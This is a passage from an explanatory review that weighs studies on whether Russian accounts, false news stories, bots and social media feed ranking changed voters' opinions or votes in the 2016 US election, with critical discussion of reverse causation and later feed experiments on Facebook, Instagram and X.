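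The Russian operation could also have affected people who never had a Russian tweet in their feeds. Tech Policy Press, summarizing the Mueller report on Russian interference, notes that American news outlets quoted tweets from the agency's accounts and that members of Trump's campaign reposted their content. A voter who read such a tweet in a newspaper would count as unexposed. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, damaging trust in elections.

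### Jamieson's case that Russia helped Trump

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, made the fullest argument for an effect on votes in her 2018 book *Cyberwar*. She argued that Russian intervention probably helped to elect Trump. Her case rests partly on how closely messages from Russian accounts matched what his campaign needed. The messages encouraged groups such as conservative Christians and veterans to vote, and discouraged Black voters and Sanders supporters from backing Clinton.

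The stolen Democratic emails are a larger part of Jamieson's argument. WikiLeaks began publishing emails from Clinton's campaign chairman on 7 October, shortly after a recording emerged in which Trump boasted about groping women. News organizations reported on the emails for the rest of the campaign, and debate moderators asked Clinton about passages from her private speeches. In survey data, Jamieson found that viewers of the last two debates came to see Clinton as less forthright, while people who did not watch them did not.

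Reverse causation is a weaker objection here than it is to the statistical studies, because voters' opinions did not cause the emails to be stolen. But people choose whether to watch debates, and those who watched also heard Trump attack Clinton on other subjects. The debate comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a question about the emails from the effect of everything else.

Jamieson's argument about the hacked emails is compatible with the findings of Eady and colleagues, who say their study does not cover hacking. Her argument about the Russian accounts conflicts more with their findings, since the accounts' tweets rarely reached the Democrats she thought they might discourage. But she also considered Facebook and other platforms, where the audience may have been different. The emails were largely genuine, so even a strong effect from them would be little evidence about the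 effect of false news.

### Obama voters who believed false stories

Richard Gunther, Paul Beck and Erik Nisbet of Ohio State University surveyed 1,600 people after the election and concentrated on the 585 who had voted for Democrat Barack Obama in 2012. Of these, 77% had voted for Clinton, 10% for Trump and 4% for minor candidates, and 8% had not voted, according to PRNEWS's *What Communicators Can Learn From New Study Looking at How Fake News*... The researchers also asked whether three false statements were true, including that the Pope had endorsed Trump, which about 8% of the Obama voters believed.

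| False statements believed | Share of Obama voters who voted for Clinton |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| One | 61% |
| Two or three | 17% |

These figures come from the researchers' article for The Conversation, *Could "fake news" have helped determine the outcome of the 2016 presidential election?* The Benton Institute's *A new study suggests fake news might have won Donald Trump the 2016 election* reports that, after the researchers controlled for other influences such as party and dislike of Clinton, Obama voters who believed a false statement were still 3.9 times as likely to abandon the Democrats as those who believed none. The researchers estimated that false stories had dissuaded about 4% of Obama's voters from supporting Clinton.

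Obama voters were about half of the electorate, so 4% of them would be roughly 2% of all voters. That is more than three times Trump's combined lead in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which was 0.6%, or 77,744 votes. "Even a modest impact of fake news might have been decisive", the researchers wrote, as quoted in Sunny 95's *OSU study*.

The survey took place once, after people had voted, so it cannot show whether they believed false stories before deciding how to vote. Suppose 200 of 1,000 Obama voters turned against Clinton solely over trade. If 40% of those 200 later believed a damaging false story about her, compared with 5% of the other 800, then 67% of believers (80 of 120) would have turned against her, compared with 14% of non-believers (120 of 880). Believers would be almost five times as likely to have turned against her, even though the story changed no votes.

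There is good reason to think that voters' choice of candidate shapes what they believe. The Nation's *New Studies Cast Doubt on Cherished Conventional Wisdom From 2016* reports that Ruy Teixeira and Robert Griffin, who worked with interviews of the same 8,000 voters around the 2012 and 2016 elections, say voters often change their opinions to match their preferred candidate. Allcott and Gentzkow also found that Republicans readily believed anti-Clinton headlines that had never circulated, so people can believe a story they had not seen before.

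Adjusting for dislike of Clinton does not solve the problem, because the survey measured that after the election too. If false stories made people dislike her, the adjustment would hide part of the stories' effect. If people who already disliked her were more likely to believe the stories, and the survey measured their dislike imperfectly, the estimated effect would still be too large after the adjustment. Gunther, Beck and Nisbet acknowledge that a single survey cannot prove that the stories caused anyone to leave the Democrats.

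### Russian retweets and Trump's polls

Damian Ruck and his team at the University of Tennessee compared the weekly popularity of the Internet Research Agency's tweets with Trump's standing in opinion polls during 2016. They checked whether each series helped to predict the other, using a method similar to Bovet and Makse's test of who led whom. A gain of 25,000 retweets in a week, or about ten more per tweet, predicted a rise of about 1% in Trump's poll numbers, according to *The Washington Post*. The retweets came about a week before the change in the polls.

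Trump's polls did not predict later retweets of the Russian accounts, which is evidence against the simplest form of reverse causation, that a rise in his support made those accounts more popular. Ruck wrote that the result also held after accounting for the popularity of Trump's own Twitter account, and that the propaganda may have helped change minds in his favor. But as Reason (2019) pointed out, the team had cautioned that prediction is not causality and that something else might have driven both the retweets and the polls.

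Ordinary campaign news could easily have made retweets of Russian accounts rise before the polls moved. On 28 October, for example, the FBI director told Congress that the bureau was looking at more emails connected with Clinton. Trump's supporters could have retweeted posts about it from the Russian account @TEN_GOP within minutes. Pollsters take days to interview people, and polling averages take longer to move. Retweets would therefore tend to come first even if the Russian tweets had no effect on anyone's opinion.

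The implied effect is also implausibly large. If the 1% means one percentage point, that is about 1.4 million of the 137 million people who voted, or 55 new Trump supporters for every extra retweet. It is also about six times Eady and colleagues' upper bound for the whole eight months, which was 0.16% of adults. Their study is better evidence on this point because it follows individuals, whereas Ruck's team could not tell whether the people who saw the tweets were the ones who changed their minds.

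Serafino and Zhou (2023) applied a similar timing test to a much larger group of accounts that Twitter had suspended, about 60 for every Russian one. They concluded that these accounts had influenced undecided voters and weak supporters of the candidates. Their result has the same weakness, and it concerns activity on Twitter, not votes.

### A misread estimate about bots

In May 2018 several newspapers, including The National in *Twitter bots may have helped Trump and Brexit, study says*, reported that bots might have added 3.23 percentage points to Trump's vote. The number came from a working paper by three economists, but their calculation had the opposite sign, which implied that bots had helped Clinton.

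In the published version, *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021) moved the calculation to an appendix and revised the figure to 3.62 points. They collected tweets from the month before and the month after the election and kept about seven million that clearly supported one candidate. They classed an account as a bot if it behaved suspiciously on most days, for example by tweeting unusually often, posting at night or repeating the same message. These accounts were 0.2% of the total and posted 8% of the tweets, though some may have belonged to very active people, such as the supersharers.

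The calculation had three steps:

1. They estimated how much human tweeting rose after bursts of bot tweeting, in ten-minute intervals, and used this to work out what people would have tweeted without bots.
2. On the day before the election, 48.09% of the human tweets supported Trump. Without bots, they estimated, the share would have been 54.13%.
3. Across the states, each extra percentage point of pro-Trump tweets went with 0.60 more points of Trump's vote. They multiplied the difference of 6.04 points by 0.60 and got 3.62.

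Reverse causation matters most in the last step. A state where a larger share of people support Trump will produce a larger share of pro-Trump tweets. The 0.60 therefore mostly measures how well tweets reflect the voters in a state, and it cannot be used to estimate how many votes would change if bots altered the tweets.

The direction of the result also depends on the day chosen. Tweets for Clinton surged just before the election, while tweets for Trump were steadier. Gorodnichenko and colleagues attributed part of the Clinton surge to bots, and they say the relationship between tweets and votes is not causal. Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018) noted that the estimate favored Clinton and called the evidence "pretty thin stuff".

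They also looked for people who changed sides. Among 14,124 active accounts, about 6% tweeted in support of one candidate, then retweeted a bot that supported the other, and then tweeted in support of that other candidate. But they gave no comparable figure for people who changed sides without retweeting a bot. Posting a hashtag for a candidate also doesn't mean voting for that candidate.

### Twitter as a whole may have cost Trump votes

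Another kind of evidence avoids reverse causation by using differences in Twitter use that began in 2007, long before Trump ran for president. That March, Twitter promoted itself at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, and its growth rate quadrupled. People who joined at the festival went home and brought in their friends, so some counties had more Twitter users than similar ones for years afterward.

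Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, used this accident to estimate Twitter's effect on voting. The people who joined at the festival resembled other early users, as Bocconi University explains, but had far more influence on where Twitter later became popular. Before Twitter existed, the counties they came from had voted much like other counties. If these counties moved away from Trump in 2016, the extra Twitter users are a likely reason.

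In an article for VoxEU, researchers estimated that 10% more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's 2016 vote share by about 0.2 percentage points. They calculated a persuasion rate of 8.6%, meaning that Twitter changed the votes of roughly 8.6% of the people it reached whose vote could have changed. Twitter also lowered Trump's share in 2020, but it had little effect on elections to Congress or on earlier presidential elections. The researchers think that Twitter's relatively liberal content turned moderate voters against him.

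The main remaining doubt is whether the festival counties differed in some way that mattered only when Trump was on the ballot. Counties that sent people to a technology and music festival may have had many young professionals who would have disliked Trump, though not other Republicans, even without Twitter. The similar voting before 2016 cannot rule this out, because Trump had not yet been a candidate.

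The study measures the effect of Twitter as a whole, including ordinary news, jokes, false stories, Trump's own tweets and arguments about them. If false stories gained Trump 0.3 points in a county while everything else on Twitter lost him 2.3, the study would find a loss of 2.0 points and could not detect the gain. Its findings are therefore compatible with false news having helped him.

The finding by Fujiwara and colleagues counts against one argument for dismissing the effect of false news, that nothing people see on Twitter could change many votes. Eady and colleagues rely partly on earlier research showing that campaign advertisements have very small effects. If Fujiwara and colleagues are right, years of using Twitter can have a larger effect than a few advertisements. To work out which part of the platform was responsible, researchers would have to change one part of what people saw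 and leave the rest alone, as they later did in experiments on the feed.

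## Whether changing the feed changes opinions

Three teams have changed what people saw in their social media feeds and then measured their political opinions. Moving Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed in 2020 had no detectable effect on their attitudes. In 2023, X users who moved from a chronological feed to a ranked one became slightly more conservative on current issues. In 2024, moving hostile political posts up or down in X's ranked feed changed how warmly people felt about the other party. None of the experiments tested false news separately.

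### Why researchers have to assign the feeds

People who choose ranked and chronological feeds also differ in other ways, so a survey comparing their opinions would not isolate the effect of the feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues surveyed X users in 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). The 24% with the chronological feed were older than the rest and more likely to be white and to have graduated from college. They also used X more, and more of them used it for serious news (73% against 68%).

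The algorithm also uses people's past reactions to rank their posts, so their feeds would match their opinions even if no post had ever persuaded anyone. Random assignment solves both problems because the groups start out alike on average, so any later difference in opinion too large to be chance must come from the feed.

No known experiment measured how changing the Twitter feed affected opinions in 2016. Twitter could have measured this, because it was keeping a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed as a control group. That would be about 670,000 of its 67 million monthly users in the United States, and the company could have surveyed a few thousand of them after the election, along with users who had the ranked feed. Outsiders cannot make this comparison now, because only Twitter knows which accounts were in the control group, and only about 15 of the 1,496 Twitter users whom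 Eady and colleagues interviewed would have been in it.

### A chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of the three experiments, run with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual ranked feed. Participants answered up to five surveys.

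Under the agreement, Meta could reject a research question or design only if it was illegal, infeasible or a threat to privacy, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration, still thought Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes him as also calling the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

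People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and liked, shared and commented less. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Iyer reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds and uncivil content fell by almost half.

Users' opinions did not change detectably. The researchers measured issue polarization (how far apart people are on policy), affective polarization (how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other), political knowledge, and whether people voted. The estimated effect on affective polarization was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. Any effect on the average user was very small.

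Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short for opinions to change. They also pointed out that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, the same problem as in Twitter's long-running experiment.

Two companion experiments changed other parts of Facebook's feed over the same period. In one, users saw no reshared posts, the equivalent of a Twitter feed without retweets. They saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and became less well informed, but no more or less polarized. Reshares had brought them more reliable news than unreliable news. In the other, which Nyhan led, the researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including belief in false claims. This is the closest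 any of these experiments came to testing whether a feed makes people believe false news, but the reduction applied to true and false posts alike.

### Meta's changes during the experiment

The control group's feed changed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day and overlapped with the experiment.

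This weakens the finding that Facebook's ranking protected people from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the 24% drop came entirely from the emergency changes and applied from election day onward, it affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Without the changes, the share would have been about 32% lower in the ranked feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the timing of most of the changes is not public.

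Guess and colleagues wrote in the original article that their results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used". This only partly answers the criticism, because they meant alternatives to Facebook's usual ranking, not changes to the usual ranking itself.

The criticism applies less to the results on attitudes. The chronological group saw much more untrustworthy content than the control group, whatever the reason, and did not become detectably more polarized. But the emergency changes could have hidden a benefit of the chronological feed. If Facebook's ordinary ranking made people more hostile and the emergency version did not, an experiment in a normal year might have found that switching ranking off reduced hostility.

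### Switching ranking on and off at X

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation. By 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks that summer. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second.

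About three quarters of the participants were already using the ranked feed, so the random assignment produced two experiments, one testing the effect of switching ranking on and the other the effect of switching it off.

| Second survey | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
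| Average share of policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching ranking on raised the priority people gave to Republican issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised the share who viewed the investigations of Trump as unacceptable by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 10.2), or about 32 of the 580 people. With so many questions, a few could show an effect by chance, so the researchers also combined all the answers on policy and current events into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, which would be very unlikely by chance (P = 0.004).

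Switching ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions, and the combined index moved by only 0.02 standard deviations. This half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other half, so it could have detected a change as large as the one found there.

Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt about the two parties. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues, such as crime, change faster than political identity, which might take much longer than a few weeks to shift. The effect on opinions came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

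About 15% of participants said they had not mostly kept to their assigned feed. Gauthier and colleagues still counted them in their assigned groups, as Huszár and colleagues had done, and found very similar results when they adjusted for the people who had switched.

### Why switching ranking off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think that ranking changes whom people follow, and that posts from the new accounts keep appearing after people leave the ranked feed. For example, the ranked feed might show a user posts by a conservative activist she has never heard of. If she likes them and follows the activist, she will still see the activist's posts when she goes back to the chronological feed a month later.

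The data on accounts fit this explanation. X's ranked feed contained more posts by conservative activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many from news organizations. People whom the researchers switched to the ranked feed then followed more conservative accounts, by 0.17 standard deviations, but not more liberal ones. A browser extension recorded both feeds for some participants, regardless of which one they were using. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching ranking off did not significantly change whom people followed.

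The table also supports the explanation. After seven weeks, the 580 people who had switched to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along (42.5% and 43.3% on priorities, 40.9% and 41.0% on Zelensky). We would expect this if ranking had influenced the existing users before the experiment began.

The experiment's weak point is that people had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed had turned ranking off, and may have reacted to it differently from people who had kept it on. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and other characteristics, and the difference between the effects of switching ranking on and switching it off remained. But they acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The experiment also had no group that switched ranking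 on and then off again, which would have tested directly whether the effect lasts.

Experiments in which people stop using a platform offer some indirect support, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization.

The direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. The data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever draws reactions, which happened to be conservative posts at the time. He thinks the same kind of ranking could favor other views on another platform or in another country.

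### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues kept X's ranked feed but changed the position of one kind of post. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who had at least some politics in their feeds and asked them to use X in a web browser with an extension installed.

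Each time a participant opened the feed, the extension sent the posts to an AI model, which picked out the political ones and scored them on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and distrust of other people. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of these signs. About a third of the political posts met this threshold, or roughly one post in ten overall.

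For the first three days the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it worked in one of two ways:

- In the first experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a random half or so of the participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than the control group.
- In the second, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

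Participants then rated the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted alike. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that 2.1 degrees is about as much as Americans' feelings toward the other party had cooled in three years.

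People also reported less anger and sadness while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it's unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Both estimates are uncertain. The interval for the 2.1-degree estimate runs from 0.15 to 4.06, which barely excludes zero. The two experiments are more convincing together because opposite changes to the feed produced opposite changes in feeling. They show that the content of a feed can affect hostility between the parties, but neither compared a ranked feed with a chronological one, so they don't show that X's ranking algorithm increases hostility.

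A larger and longer experiment found a similar but weaker effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. Some moved constructive posts up, and one added news from reliable outlets. Taken together, they reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which included narrowing the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The 2020 Facebook experiment had a margin of error of about 0.03, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size. But participants in the 2024–25 experiment used the new rankings only on their computers, and fewer than half answered the final survey.

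### What carries over to 2016

| | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, 2023 | X, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 44,000 | 4,965 | 1,256 |
| Length of the change | Three months | Seven weeks | One week |
| What the researchers changed | Switched ranking off | Switched ranking on or off | Moved hostile political posts within the ranked feed |
| Effect on opinions | None detected | More conservative on current issues when switched on, none when switched off | Warmer or colder feelings toward the other party, by 2 to 2.5 degrees |

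In February and March 2016, Twitter moved nearly all its users from a chronological feed to a partly ranked one. The closest match in these experiments is the group of 580 people whom Gauthier and colleagues switched to ranking. Guess and colleagues' null result is less relevant because they studied people who had used ranked feeds for years. If ranking has lasting effects on whom people follow, switching it off in 2020 could have had little effect on their opinions even if switching it on had changed them earlier.

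But the ranked feed of 2023 was very different from the one in 2016. The proposed cause depends on people discovering new accounts in the ranked feed, which rarely showed them any in 2016.

Twitter also ranked much less of the feed in 2016. If the effect were proportional to the ranked share of what people read, the 5.5 points on Trump would shrink to about 1.3 for a user who saw 12 ranked tweets out of 50. Nobody has tested whether the effect is proportional.

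The direction of any effect in 2016 is also uncertain. Gauthier and colleagues write that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, citing Huszár and colleagues. That experiment began in 2016, but the tweets in it date from 2020. By 2023 Musk owned the platform, which Gauthier and colleagues think is important because the effects may depend on the owner's preferences. Their participants' views on current issues changed but their party loyalty did not, and they did not measure votes, so the result cannot be converted into an effect on the 2016 vote.

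Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on a whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modeling study, found that a chronological feed consistently made the online debate less divided into separate camps, although Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on individual users' polarization. Twitter changed almost everyone's feed at once in 2016, so the change could have had network-wide effects in addition to any effect on individual opinions. The modeling study relies on assumptions about how people would react and did not cover the 2016 campaign.

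Averages can hide the effects of false news, because a small share of people see most of it. In Grinberg and colleagues' panel, 1% of the members had 80% of the exposures to fake news sources. Among the 580 people who switched to ranking in 2023, 1% is about six people. If false stories had changed the opinions of three of them, the average would have moved by about half a percentage point, far too little for the experiment to detect.

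To isolate the effect of false news, researchers would have to change only how much of it people see. A browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used could move links to listed fake news sites up or down in the feed. But the researchers would have to deliberately recruit heavy readers of those sites, because a random sample of 1,256 people would include only about a dozen.
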